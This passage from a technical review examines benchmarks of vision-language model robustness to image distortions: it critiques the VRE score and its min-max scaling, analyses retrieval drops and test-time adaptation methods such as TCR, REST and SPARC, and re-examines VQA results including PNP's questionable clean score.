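Ishmam and colleagues combine several aspects of the fall in one score, Visual Robustness Error (VRE), where lower is better. For one model and one distortion, let E₀ be the clean error and E₁ to E₅ the errors at the five severities. The parts are:

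first drop = (E₁ − E₀) / E₀

range = (largest E − smallest E) / smallest E

slope = Σ (l − 2.5) Eₗ / 17.5, summed over levels l = 0 to 5

average error = (E₀ + E₁ + … + E₅) / 6

average difference = (E₁ + … + E₅) / 5 − E₀

The first drop measures sensitivity to the mildest distortion, and the range measures the total spread. The slope of the straight line that best fits the errors measures how quickly they grow with severity. The paper lists levels 1 to 5, but its published range, slope and average error match the error rates only if the clean images count as level 0.

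Under shot noise, for example, ViLT's error rises from 28.7% on clean images to 32.6%, 37.4%, 46.0%, 52.6% and 56.9% as the noise gets stronger. BLIP's error rises from 21.8% to 28.1%, 32.8%, 41.0%, 47.1% and 53.3%.

| Part, under shot noise | ViLT | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| First drop | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Range | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Slope | 6.0 points per level | 6.4 points per level |
| Average error | 42% | 37% |
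| Average difference | 16.4 points | 18.7 points |

BLIP makes fewer errors than ViLT at every level, yet ViLT has the better value for every part of the score except average error. When two models lose the same number of points, dividing the first drop by the clean error makes the result depend on base accuracy, although Ishmam and colleagues argue that it removes this dependence. A two-point rise in error gives a first drop of 0.05 for a model that starts with 40% error and 0.20 for one that starts with 10%. The range depends on base accuracy in the same way.

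The parts also overlap, because the fifth (average error) can be calculated from the clean error and the fourth (average difference). With the clean images included, the average error equals the clean error plus five sixths of the average difference. Four of the five parts measure change from the clean state or between levels, and only one measures how many errors the model makes.

Because the parts have different units and ranges, Ishmam and colleagues rescale each of them to run from 0 to 1:

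scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum used for scaling come from all 84 pairs of a model and a distortion. Each model's VRE is a weighted average of the five parts, after the scaled values for each part are averaged over the 14 distortions. Lower is better. With the default weight of 0.2 for each part, ViLT comes first with a VRE of 0.230, followed by LLaVA-1.5-7B at 0.258 and BLIP at 0.286. When average error has a weight of 0.6 and the other parts 0.1 each, LLaVA-1.5-13B comes first. ViLT stays first when any other part has the larger weight.

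### When another model joins the comparison

Min-max scaling makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the test. Suppose that a simplified score averages just two scaled parts, range and average error, under one distortion. Models A, B and C are in the original comparison, and D joins later:

| Model | Range | Average error | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 35% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
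| B | 1.0 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 1.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| D | 3.0 | 30% | | 0.60 |

Adding D to the comparison moves B ahead of A in robustness, although the answers from A and B haven't changed. D's error might rise from 10% to 40%, which gives it a range of 3.0. That widens the scale for the range from 1.0 unit to 2.5 units, so A's advantage over B on this part of the score shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. The scale for average error stays the same, so B keeps the same advantage there.

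Other fields that rank options have the same problem. *Absolute Ranking* (2024) discusses it in tests of optimisation algorithms, where adding algorithm C should not reverse the order of A and B. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026), which concerns decisions with several criteria, gives an example in which adding an option worse than all the others changes their order. The remedy is to fix the ends of the scale before the test. *PEJWAK* (2026) proves, for its own ranking method, that fixed bounds preserve the order of the remaining options. For VRE, 0% and 100% would be natural bounds for the average error. The first drop and the range have no natural upper limit because their denominators can be close to zero.

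In Ishmam and colleagues' study, PNP, the captioning chain, widens the scale because it has the highest first drop, average error and average difference. Its error jumps by 22 to 25 points at the mildest level of every distortion, even a slight change in brightness, and then grows slowly. Such a large jump for every distortion may reflect a difference in how the clean and distorted tests were run.

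Excluding PNP and recalculating VRE from the published error rates raises ViLT's score from 0.230 to about 0.285 and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 0.258 to about 0.296. ViLT stays first, but its lead shrinks from 0.028 to about 0.011, which is little more than the discrepancy between the paper's two values for ViLT, 0.230 and 0.221.

### What an average assumes about frequency

A plain average over distortions, like the one for ImageNet-C, treats each distortion as equally common. It also gives more weight to types of distortion with more entries. Four of Ishmam and colleagues' 14 distortions are kinds of noise and two are kinds of blur, so noise counts twice as much as blur. Averaging over severities likewise assumes that barely visible damage is as common as the most severe damage.

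These assumptions can decide the ranking. With equal weights, ViLT's relative drop is 7.8% and LLaVA-1.5-7B's is 8.4%. Under zoom blur and snow, however, ViLT loses more:

| Relative drop | ViLT | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 21.0% | 16.9% |
| Snow | 15.4% | 11.9% |
| Average of the other 12 | 6.1% | 7.3% |

Zoom blur and snow together have a weight of 2/14, or 14%. If they made up more than about a quarter of the distorted photographs, in equal shares, LLaVA-1.5-7B would have the smaller relative drop. That might well happen with photographs from a vehicle's forward-facing camera in a snowy country, but it would not with compressed holiday photographs sent to an online service.

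A tester who knows roughly which images a system will receive can calculate its expected accuracy directly:

expected accuracy = w₀ × clean accuracy + Σ w(c) × accuracy under distortion c

The weights are the shares of clean and distorted images and add up to 1. BLIP has a higher weighted average than ViLT whatever the weights, because it is more accurate on the clean images and under every distortion. If each of two models is more accurate under some conditions, the ranking can depend on the weights, so readers need the separate result for each distortion as well as the published average.

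## Drops in image-text retrieval

Qiu and colleagues built the first broad distortion benchmark for retrieval in 2022, and later studies still use their list of distortions. They tested each model on all 85 distorted versions of the Flickr30K and COCO test photographs, with clean captions. They tested CLIP and TCL both straight from pre-training (zero-shot) and after fine-tuning on the dataset.

These RSUM scores on Flickr30K are out of 600 and cover both retrieval directions. Each distortion's score is an average over its five severities.

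| Model | Clean | Average of 17 distortions | Relative drop | Zoom blur | Pixelation | Stylize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 533.7 | 499.2 | 6.5% | 457.8 | 469.5 | 447.6 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 544.3 | 499.3 | 8.3% | 444.4 | 453.9 | 436.9 |
| TCL, zero-shot | 563.8 | 427.4 | 24.2% | 251.3 | 247.2 | 343.4 |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 573.4 | 516.2 | 10.0% | 397.3 | 372.0 | 448.7 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 577.7 | 527.3 | 8.7% | 416.1 | 435.9 | 464.1 |

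Fine-tuned BLIP lost 9.2% and fine-tuned ViLT 21.7%.

The averages combine very different drops for different distortions. Zero-shot CLIP lost fewer than four points under either glass blur or brightness changes, but 86 under style transfer, which repaints a photograph in another style. Zoom blur cut zero-shot TCL's score from 563.8 to 251.3, a loss of 55%, and pixelation cut it slightly more.

Zoom blur was the most or second most harmful distortion for all five models in Qiu and colleagues' table on both Flickr30K and COCO, but it was the worst in only five of these ten cases. The scores therefore don't fully support their conclusion that zoom blur "consistently shows the highest impact". On Flickr30K, it was the worst distortion only for ALBEF, while stylization did the most harm to both versions of CLIP and pixelation to both versions of TCL. On COCO, zoom blur was the worst for four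 of the five models, though it lowered zero-shot CLIP's score by only 0.1 points more than snow did.

Glass blur and brightness changes did the least damage. Glass blur may do less harm because it leaves the main things in a scene in place, and captions usually name those things. Qiu and colleagues also tested ordinary image classifiers and again found zoom blur very damaging and brightness changes mild. Much of the harm therefore probably occurs in the image encoder, before the caption plays any part.

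Drops were larger on COCO for both versions of CLIP (11.2% and 14.7%), fine-tuned TCL (13.3%) and ALBEF (13.1%). COCO's test gallery has 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions, five times as many as Flickr30K's, so a small error in a query's vector is more likely to produce a wrong match. Zero-shot TCL and ViLT showed the opposite pattern, with drops of 22.1% and 19.3%.

### Why some models lose more

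Qiu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's drop is small because it was trained on 400 million pairs, but fine-tuning complicates this explanation. Fine-tuned CLIP has the same pre-training but a larger relative drop, because fine-tuning raised its RSUM by 10.6 points on clean images and only 0.1 on distorted ones. For TCL, fine-tuning added 9.6 points on clean images and 88.8 on distorted ones. A short round of training on Flickr30K therefore closed most of the gap between TCL and CLIP, which the amount of pre-training data cannot explain.

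A smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, did much worse in tests by Mao and colleagues, where its image-to-text RSUM fell by 17%. Its clean RSUM over both directions is 504.8, compared with 533.7 for the CLIP in Qiu and colleagues' table, so the two studies clearly used different versions. The difference in direction does not explain the whole gap, because ViT-B/32 lost 45.6 points in one direction alone, while the stronger CLIP lost 34.5 over both. Radford and colleagues trained their models on the same data, so model size is a more likely cause, although the two studies may also have prepared the images differently.

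The second proposal concerns BLIP, which learns both to match captions to images and to write them. Qiu and colleagues call BLIP the most robust model under both image and text distortion and credit its generative training. BLIP had the smallest drop when they distorted the captions (3.9% on Flickr30K), but under image distortion it came fourth of the seven entries, behind ALBEF and both versions of CLIP. ALBEF has a similar design but isn't trained to write captions, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that learning to write captions protects retrieval from damaged images.

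They also recommend an objective that compares images with other images, as one of TCL's does. They base this on tests of visual reasoning and entailment (deciding whether a sentence follows from a picture), where TCL's performance dropped less than ALBEF's. In retrieval, however, fine-tuned TCL dropped slightly more than ALBEF on both datasets. Zero-shot TCL had the largest drop of all, although its pre-training included more kinds of altered images than CLIP's. Because the models differ in data, size and objectives, comparing their results cannot show which of these caused the differences.

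### Crowding and the modality gap

In *Test-Time Adaptation for Cross-Modal Retrieval with Query Shift*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that the vectors of unfamiliar queries, including distorted ones, crowd together in the shared space and move away from the gallery, the collection that the model searches. Crowding makes the queries harder to tell apart, and moving away from the gallery disturbs their alignment with the captions.

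Let z₁ to z_N be the query vectors, each of length 1, z̄ their average, and ḡ the average of the gallery vectors. The two quantities are:

uniformity = (1/N) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖

modality gap = ‖z̄ − ḡ‖

Uniformity is the average distance of the queries from their centre, so it falls when they crowd together. The modality gap is the distance between the centre of the queries and the centre of the gallery. Some gap is normal because these models put images and captions in different regions of the embedding space even without distortion.

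A made-up example with two coordinates shows how both changes cause errors. The gallery holds caption a at (0.80, 0.60) and caption b at (−0.28, 0.96). Image A belongs to caption a and image B to caption b.

| Query | Vector | Similarity to a | Similarity to b | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.00 | a |
| B, clean | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 | 0.96 | b |
| A, distorted | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.84 | b (wrong) |
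| B, distorted | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 | 0.94 | b |

Distortion lowers the uniformity from 0.60 to 0.45 and widens the gap from 0.26 to 0.43. To see why image A now retrieves the wrong caption, split its similarity to a caption g into two parts:

zᵢ · g = z̄ · g + (zᵢ − z̄) · g

The first part depends only on the centre of the queries, so it favours the same captions whatever the image shows. The second part depends on how the image deviates from that centre. After distortion, the centre lies at (−0.16, 0.88) and favours caption b by 0.49. Image A's deviation favours caption a by only 0.45, so caption b ranks higher.

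Doubling every query's distance from the centre fixes the error, because it raises image A's own preference for a to 0.89, which outweighs the common preference for b. Moving the queries so that their centre matches the gallery's also fixes it, by removing the common preference. Rescaling each query to length 1 afterwards doesn't change the ranking, because it divides all of that query's similarities by the same number.

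Li and colleagues tried both operations on real vectors from BLIP. Spreading the queries out improved Recall@1. Narrowing the gap improved retrieval up to a point, then made it worse. They used ordinary COCO photographs and a version of BLIP that they had not fine-tuned on COCO, so the test covered a shift to a new dataset rather than blur or noise.

In the same setting, they measured both quantities after applying six correction methods. For image queries, methods with higher uniformity and a smaller gap also had higher recall, from Tent (uniformity 0.82, gap 0.74, recall 61.7%) to their own method (0.93, 0.63 and 68.9%). Because the two quantities change together, these results can't show which matters more. The one exception was with text queries, where SAR had lower uniformity than Tent (0.74 against 0.85) but a smaller gap and higher recall (46.6% against 41.7%).

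### Correcting the model as queries arrive

The method, TCR, adjusts a model without labels while it is in use, an approach called test-time adaptation. To test it on distorted images, Li and colleagues built COCO-C and Flickr-C by applying 16 of Qiu and colleagues' 17 distortions, omitting stylization. They fine-tuned BLIP on the clean dataset, then distorted only the queries, so that the distortion was the only unfamiliar part of the test.

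TCR takes 64 queries at a time, finds the nearest caption for each one, and turns each query's similarities to all of these captions into probabilities. The entropy of the probabilities measures the model's uncertainty, and is low when one caption stands out. Limiting the candidates makes this measure more useful, because with 25,000 captions the probability would be spread over too many irrelevant ones.

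The program next looks for queries that the distortion seems to have affected least. It scores each query z and its nearest caption g as follows:

score = 2‖z − g‖ − (‖z − z̄‖ + ‖g − ḡ‖)

Here ḡ is the centre of the shortlisted captions. The score is low if the query and caption are close to each other but far from their own centres. TCR keeps the 30% of pairs with the lowest scores. They provide an estimate of the normal modality gap, Δ₀, and a limit for entropy, E₀, which is the highest entropy among them. Three losses then guide the correction:

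uniformity loss = average of exp(−‖zᵢ − z̄‖ / 10)

gap loss = (Δ − Δ₀)²

entropy loss = Σ wᵢEᵢ / (number of queries with wᵢ > 0), where wᵢ = max(1 − Eᵢ/E₀, 0)

The uniformity loss falls as queries move away from their centre. The gap loss pulls the current gap, Δ, towards the estimated normal value instead of zero, consistent with the finding that closing the gap too far does harm. The entropy loss makes the model's predictions more confident, but gives more weight to queries that already have low entropy. If E₀ is 2, a query with an entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with an entropy of 2.5 gets no weight because its nearest caption is probably wrong.

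TCR adds up the three losses and updates only the normalisation layers of the query encoder, which rescale and shift values inside the network. The gallery vectors stay as they were. These are the image-to-text Recall@1 scores for the smaller of two BLIP models, averaged over the 16 distortions at severity 5:

| | COCO-C | Flickr-C |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP without correction | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| Best of five earlier methods | 49.3% | 65.2% |
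| Spreading and shifting the vectors, no training | 52.7% | 69.4% |
| TCR | 59.1% | 72.4% |

TCR helped most where BLIP had done worst. On COCO-C, Recall@1 rose from 8.4% to 32.2% under zoom blur, but only from 68.0% to 73.7% under glass blur. With TCR, the smaller BLIP also beat the uncorrected larger one, which scored 51.8% on COCO-C. The tables omit scores on clean images, so they don't show what share of the original loss TCR recovered.

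The version without training is the best evidence for the geometric account. It doubles each query's distance from the centre and moves the queries to restore the estimated gap, without changing the network. This cannot restore detail that the encoder has lost, yet it gained 7.7 points on COCO-C and 8.8 on Flickr-C. The vectors for many of those queries must therefore still have contained enough information to find the right caption.

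The evidence for the full method is less clear. When Li and colleagues tested the losses separately, again on ordinary COCO photographs, the entropy loss alone raised image-to-text Recall@1 from 59.3% to 67.4%. The uniformity loss alone reached 64.9%, the gap loss 64.3%, and all three together 68.9%. The entropy loss therefore helped most by itself, even though it has the weakest connection to crowding and the gap, perhaps because making matches more decisive also spreads the queries out.

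### Mixed distortions

A search engine would not normally receive 64 photographs in a row with the same kind of damage. Li, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval*, tested a more realistic stream in which each query has a randomly chosen distortion. The study, from November 2025, also introduced a successor to TCR called REST. The scores are again image-to-text Recall@1 for BLIP on distorted COCO images:

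| | One distortion at a time | Random distortion for each query |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP without correction | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Tent | 43.0% | 12.8% |
| EATA | 49.3% | 38.2% |
| TCR | 59.2% | 48.6% |
| REST | 60.5% | 51.8% |

With one distortion at a time, REST was only slightly better than TCR, although it raised recall under zoom blur from 33.6% to 37.7%. Mixing the distortions cut TCR's gain from 14.2 points to 3.6 and REST's from 15.5 to 6.8. The vector account may explain these smaller gains. If zoom blur moves queries in one direction and snow in another, the average of a mixed batch represents neither group well, and no single shift can correct both.

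Tent, which only minimises entropy, went from slightly harmful to disastrous. A model can lower its entropy by becoming confident in wrong captions, and each update then makes the next batch worse. REST guards against this by comparing the update based on the current queries with the change that would bring the model's predictions back towards those of the original model. If the two conflict, REST removes the conflicting component. It also makes smaller updates as the predictions drift further from the original ones.

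Li and colleagues also added this safeguard to Tent. On the mixed stream, the average angle between the two directions fell from 131° to 88°, and Recall@1 recovered from 12.8% to 46.5%. For REST, the safeguard raised recall only from 50.4% to 51.8%. Most of REST's remaining advantage therefore comes from its other losses, including one that separates the best match from its closest alternatives.

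### A correction learned in advance

SPARC, which Mao and colleagues introduced in November 2026, learns a correction before use and does not adapt afterward. It applies the correction to each query separately, so it needs no batch and has no special difficulty with mixed streams. However, it needs captioned training images from the dataset, whereas TCR needs only the incoming queries and the gallery.

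CLIP itself stays frozen. A small two-layer network h takes the query vector z and proposes a change. SPARC removes the part of the change that points along z, because that would alter only the vector's length, and mixes the result with the original:

r = h(z) − (h(z) · z) z

z′ = (z + r) / ‖z + r‖

final query = 0.4z + 0.6z′, rescaled to length 1

In training, the network sees photographs with a grey rectangle over half their area and learns to move their vectors towards those of the complete photographs. A further loss penalises corrections that narrow the lead of a correct caption over its strongest rival. The developers designed SPARC for images with missing parts and for captions with missing words, and they did not train it on blur or noise. They then tested it on all 85 of Qiu and colleagues' image conditions, with clean captions in the gallery:

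| Image-to-text Recall@1, CLIP ViT-B/32 | Flickr30K, clean | Flickr30K, distorted | COCO, clean | COCO, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 79.30% | 57.81% | 50.10% | 33.33% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 78.00% | 59.56% | 51.30% | 35.40% |
| TCR | 79.10% | 63.13% | 49.60% | 39.92% |
| RVSE | 78.80% | 67.97% | 51.72% | 42.15% |
| SPARC | 80.40% | 68.08% | 54.58% | 45.13% |

Mao and colleagues also use the names COCO-C and Flickr30K-C, but they average over all five severities, so their figures are not comparable with the severity-5 results for BLIP. TCR again recovered part of the loss without raising the clean scores.

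SPARC had the highest recall in every column, but on distorted Flickr30K images it led RVSE, an older method that trains on altered images and captions, by only 0.11 points. RVSE's relative drop on Flickr30K was smaller than SPARC's (13.7% against 15.3%) because RVSE started from a lower clean score. On COCO, SPARC led by about three points and also had the smaller relative drop. SPARC's recall still fell by 12.3 points on Flickr30K and 9.5 on COCO.

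The same study independently supports the idea that a vector can keep useful information even when it no longer retrieves the right item. Mao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read object categories from CLIP's vectors. They then covered half of each image with a grey rectangle, or deleted half the words of each caption, and looked at queries that had originally retrieved the right match and had readable categories. Depending on the dataset and type of query, 22% to 31% of these queries now retrieved a wrong match first, although the classifier could still read the category. A category is much coarser than a caption, so this doesn't prove that all the necessary detail survived. Blur may also remove information that a grey rectangle leaves intact in the rest of the picture.

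### Distorting the gallery instead

Li et al. and Mao et al. distorted only the queries. Qiu et al. distorted the photographs in both retrieval directions, so half of their RSUM comes from using clean captions to search a gallery of distorted images. The vector account predicts that the same distortion will matter less in that direction.

Suppose that a caption t searches a gallery of images g₁, g₂ and so on, whose centre is ḡ. Its similarity to image j is:

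t · gⱼ = t · ḡ + t · (gⱼ − ḡ)

The first term is now the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If distortion moves the whole gallery by the same amount, every image's score changes equally. If it shrinks the distances between images by a constant factor, the differences between their scores shrink but their order stays the same. Only changes in the images' positions relative to one another can cause errors.

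The two distorted images in the earlier example show the difference. Caption a has a similarity of 0.80 to image A and 0.00 to image B, and caption b has 0.84 to image A and 0.94 to image B. Both captions retrieve the right image, but image A retrieves caption b instead of caption a.

Real distortions do not shift every image's embedding equally, so text-to-image recall will still fall. The argument also holds exactly only for models that just compare vectors, such as CLIP. In ALBEF and BLIP, a common shift may not cancel out in the fusion layers.

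Qiu and colleagues gave every photograph in the gallery the same distortion at the same level, as might happen in an archive from one faulty scanner. Most photo collections have a few blurred pictures among many sharp ones. In such a collection, a blurred photograph could rank below a sharp but less relevant one, or a group of blurred photographs could rank too high for many unrelated captions. Li and colleagues tested galleries and queries that were both unfamiliar, but they used new kinds of material, such as fashion photographs, and no synthetic distortion.

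## Drops in visual question answering

### An early test with 385 questions

*GRIT* (Gupta, Marten and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of seven vision tasks, including VQA, with 385 examples of each task set aside for distortion. Of these, 285 carry the 19 ImageNet-C distortions, with three examples for each distortion at each of five levels. The other 100 carry universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that attackers compute once to fool a network on most images. GRIT counts these attacks as a twentieth type of distortion, so about a quarter of the test does not measure the effect of ordinary image damage.

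Gupta and colleagues ran two general-purpose models on the same examples with and without distortion:

| Task | GPV-1, clean | GPV-1, distorted | GPV-2, clean | GPV-2, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 65.2% | 57.1% | 72.4% | 61.8% |
| Naming the object in a box | 58.4% | 29.1% | 86.5% | 64.7% |
| Finding an object from a description | 30.1% | 33.0% | 60.5% | 56.4% |

The relative drops on VQA were 12% and 15%, smaller than the 50% and 25% drops for naming objects. The wording of a question gives the model clues that a box around an object does not, so the language prior may account for part of the difference.

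The sample is too small to support many more conclusions. With 385 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about five points. GPV-1's score for finding described objects rose by three points under distortion, which is probably chance. The difference between the two models' drops on VQA (8.1 and 10.6 points) is no larger than that rise, so it may also be chance. Each ImageNet-C distortion has only 15 questions, too few to tell which does the most harm.

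### One model adapted in 11 ways

Chen and colleagues used a much larger test set of 5,000 VQAv2 images and about 26,300 questions. Their main model was CLIP-BART, in which a CLIP image encoder passes features to BART, a language model that writes the answer. They adapted it to the tasks in 11 ways. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model, and compacters are adapters with fewer trainable weights. LoRA multiplies two much narrower matrices to produce a correction, which it adds to the existing weight matrices. The "single" versions share one set of added parts among four tasks, and the "multiple" versions have a separate set for each task.

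These are some of the VQAv2 results at severity 5. The last column multiplies the clean score by the relative robustness.

| Method | Parameters trained | Clean accuracy | Relative robustness | Distorted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 66.75% | 84.86% | 56.6% |
| Single adapter | 4.18% | 65.35% | 85.76% | 56.0% |
| Single compacter | 2.70% | 64.47% | 85.47% | 55.1% |
| Multiple LoRA | 17.72% | 65.44% | 84.78% | 55.5% |

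Every version kept about 85% of its clean score, except the two prompt-tuned models, whose clean scores were very low. Zoom blur lowered scores the most. The results are probably so close because all the versions use the same kind of CLIP encoder and the adaptation mainly affects the language model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is not the most robust method. A likely reason is that it has the most freedom to fit the clean training images, and some of what it learns does not carry over to distorted ones. Its lead over the single adapter shrank from 1.4 points on clean images to 0.6 on distorted ones. Similarly, clean accuracy rose and relative robustness fell as the share of the training set used grew from 20% to 100%. Fine-tuning CLIP for retrieval also raised its clean score but barely changed its distorted score.

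Full fine-tuning's lead shrank under distortion, but it still had the highest accuracy of all 11 methods, so its lower relative robustness on VQAv2 reflects a higher starting accuracy. Any explanation for the lower relative robustness also has to account for LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters but was no more robust by that measure.

The choice of method mattered more on GQA, a dataset of questions about objects, their attributes and their positions. Full fine-tuning kept 89.2% of its clean score, while the single adapter, single compacter and single LoRA each kept between 82% and 83%. Chen and colleagues suggest that sharing one set of parts with other tasks hurts robustness on GQA. Multiple LoRA kept the largest share of its clean score, 91.2%, but full fine-tuning again had the highest accuracy on distorted inputs, 49.1% against 47.4% for multiple LoRA.

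### Fourteen distortions and six models

Ishmam and colleagues compared different models rather than different ways to train one model. They took 3,000 VQAv2 images with about 16,000 questions and applied 14 distortions to each image at five levels, making 70 distorted copies per image. The last column below excludes the clean images, which their published averages include.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average of five distorted levels | Published relative drop | Relative drop without clean images |
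|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 71.3% | 64.6% | 7.8% | 9% |
| BLIP | 78.2% | 69.6% | 9.3% | 11% |
| VLE | 77.1% | 67.7% | 10.2% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.3% | 70.5% | 8.4% | 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 79.8% | 71.0% | 9.2% | 11% |
| PNP | 64.8% | 40.6% | 31.2% | 37% |

Five of the models have similar drops, even though they range from ViLT's single small transformer to a language model with 13 billion parameters. Extra size helped accuracy more than robustness, as the larger LLaVA scored 1.5 points higher than the smaller one on clean images but only 0.5 points higher on distorted ones.

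PNP's drop is more than three times the average drop of the other models. Ishmam and colleagues conclude that PNP, which was not trained on VQA, is more vulnerable to distortion, but they caution against generalizing to all such models. They suggest that its image-matching and captioning parts may be fragile, though the results seem to support a simpler explanation.

### PNP's clean score

PNP comes from Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*. One part of BLIP first scores how relevant each patch of the image is to the question. A second part writes captions, each from a random sample of 20 patches that favours the relevant ones. After up to 100 captions, the text-only model UnifiedQAv2 reads them with the question and writes an answer. Tiong and colleagues tested four sizes of that last model on VQAv2:

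| Parameters in UnifiedQAv2 | Validation set | Test-dev set |
|---|---|---|
| 223 million | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| 738 million | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| 2.9 billion | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| 11.3 billion | 63.3% | 64.8% |

Ishmam and colleagues list PNP with 223 million parameters but give its clean accuracy as 64.8%. The 11.3-billion-parameter version has exactly that score on test-dev, and the 223-million version scores almost ten points lower. Running the small version on their own 16,000 questions would be very unlikely to produce 64.8%. The clean figure therefore probably comes from the original publication's results for the larger model, while the distorted scores come from the small one.

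PNP's sudden loss at the mildest levels, followed by a slow decline, supports this. Under the mildest brightness change, PNP fell to 43.0%, while BLIP lost one point and the other four models lost 0.1 points or less. If PNP were really that sensitive to a barely visible change, stronger changes would probably have lowered its score much further.

Replacing the clean score with the small version's 54.3% reduces the relative drop from 37% to 25%. A gap of 11 points remains at the mildest brightness level, so the set-up may have differed in other ways too, possibly in the number of captions. In Tiong and colleagues' tests, the 2.9-billion-parameter version scored 62.1% with 100 question-guided captions and 53.5% with five generic ones.

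If mild brightness changes lower PNP's score no more than they lower the other models' scores, its clean score in the same set-up would be about 43% or 44%. Its relative drop would then be about 6% to 8%, the smallest of the six. That would not make PNP usefully robust, because its answers would depend little on the image. Tiong and colleagues' 2.9-billion-parameter version scored 33.4% without any captions. Running the small version on the clean images would show the actual drop, and until that is done, the 31% figure is not reliable evidence about captioning chains.

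### Which distortions do the most harm

PNP also affects the published ranking of distortions, because its apparent loss of more than 20 points is part of every average. Brightness changes cause a relative drop of 6.6% with PNP included and 2.1% without it. The table below shows the average accuracy of the other five models on distorted images only. Their mean score on clean images is 76.9%.

| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 5 | Average of five levels | Relative drop |
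|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 69.9% | 44.2% | 57.3% | 25% |
| Zoom blur | 66.1% | 52.5% | 58.9% | 23% |
| Snow | 70.6% | 61.7% | 65.7% | 15% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.7% | 58.8% | 68.3% | 11% |
| Contrast | 76.0% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 10% |
| JPEG compression | 76.2% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 4% |
| Brightness | 76.7% | 72.4% | 75.0% | 3% |

Ishmam and colleagues found that shot noise and zoom blur are clearly the most harmful distortions. Zoom blur lowers scores by almost 11 points at level 1 and does more harm than shot noise at levels 1 and 2, but shot noise does more from level 3 onward. Reduced contrast lowers scores by only about three points up to level 3, then by another 17 over the last two levels. A test that used only mild distortions would rank zoom blur as the most harmful and make reduced contrast look harmless.

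Performance drops slightly more under zoom blur than under shot noise for ViLT and BLIP, but more under shot noise for VLE and both versions of LLaVA.

The large gap between shot noise and Gaussian noise may be due more to the settings than to the kind of noise. Both make an image grainy, although shot noise varies with the brightness of each pixel. Ishmam and colleagues took their functions and settings from two sources, ImageNet-C and the image-editing library imgaug, and two distortions at the same level may not be equally strong.

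### Which questions lose most

Ishmam and colleagues also report average accuracy for several question types under each distortion. They do not list scores on undistorted images by type, but accuracy under brightness changes can serve as a rough baseline because those changes do so little harm.

| Question begins | Brightness | Zoom blur | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many | 56.1% | 35.0% | 39.8% |
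| What is | 48.9% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| What color is | 71.8% | 66.3% | 55.7% |
| Is this | 84.3% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Zoom blur lowers accuracy most on counting questions, by 21 points, probably because neighbouring objects run together. However, the sample contains few counting questions. Colour questions lose less than six points, since a large red object is still mostly red after blurring. Shot noise changes the colours themselves and lowers accuracy on colour questions by 16 points. Questions that begin "Is this" usually have only two plausible answers, so a model that can no longer recognise the object will still often answer correctly by chance.

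ViLT's mistakes illustrate such losses. It counted three people instead of five and one spoon instead of two. It called yellow soap white and mistook baseball for soccer. It answered "nothing" instead of "cake" when asked what a cat was eating. Some of these answers reflect missing detail, while others, such as soccer for baseball, are plausible guesses from what remains of the scene.

### Recognising objects and reading text

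A question about the number on the front of a bus needs finer detail than a question about the bus itself, because the strokes of a digit may be only two or three pixels wide.

Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, compared the two abilities in one model, LLaVA-1.5. They applied 19 distortions at five levels to 12,578 questions from GQA and 5,000 from TextVQA, where the model must read text in the image. A typical GQA question is "Is it overcast?", and one from TextVQA asks for the year on a calendar. Usama and colleagues call the distorted sets GQA-C and TextVQA-C. These are approximate accuracies at severity 5:

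| Distortion | GQA-C | Points lost | TextVQA-C | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | | 57.5% | |
| Zoom blur | 51% | 11 | 45% | 12 |
| Pixelation | 45% | 17 | 45% | 12 |
| Elastic warping | 49% | 13 | 52% | 6 |
| Impulse noise | 50% | 12 | 53% | 4 |
| Contrast | 53% | 10 | 52% | 6 |
| Glass blur | 50% | 12 | 56% | 1 |

As expected, zoom blur was especially harmful to reading text. Even at the mildest level, it reduced TextVQA accuracy from 57.5% to about 49%, probably because it blurs the strokes of letters together. On GQA, the model still scored above 51% at the strongest level. Snow was also especially harmful to reading text, perhaps because a flake can hide a letter but rarely a whole object.

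Most of the other rows contradict it. The model lost fewer points on TextVQA than on GQA under five of the six distortions. Usama and colleagues write that contrast changes hardly affect GQA and are more noticeable in TextVQA, but by their numbers GQA lost more. Their claims about glass blur, which breaks up letters, also conflict. They describe it in one place as the blur that harms TextVQA least, with 56% at severity 5, and in another as one of the two that harm it most. The glass blur result is therefore weak evidence for either view.

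LLaVA-1.5's standard TextVQA prompt might explain why text seems so resistant to distortion. The prompt includes a list of words that a separate text-reading program has extracted from the original photograph. If Usama and colleagues used this prompt, the model could take the answer from the list even after distortion had made the letters unreadable, and the drop in accuracy would understate how much harder the text had become to read. Running the test without the list would show whether this happened.

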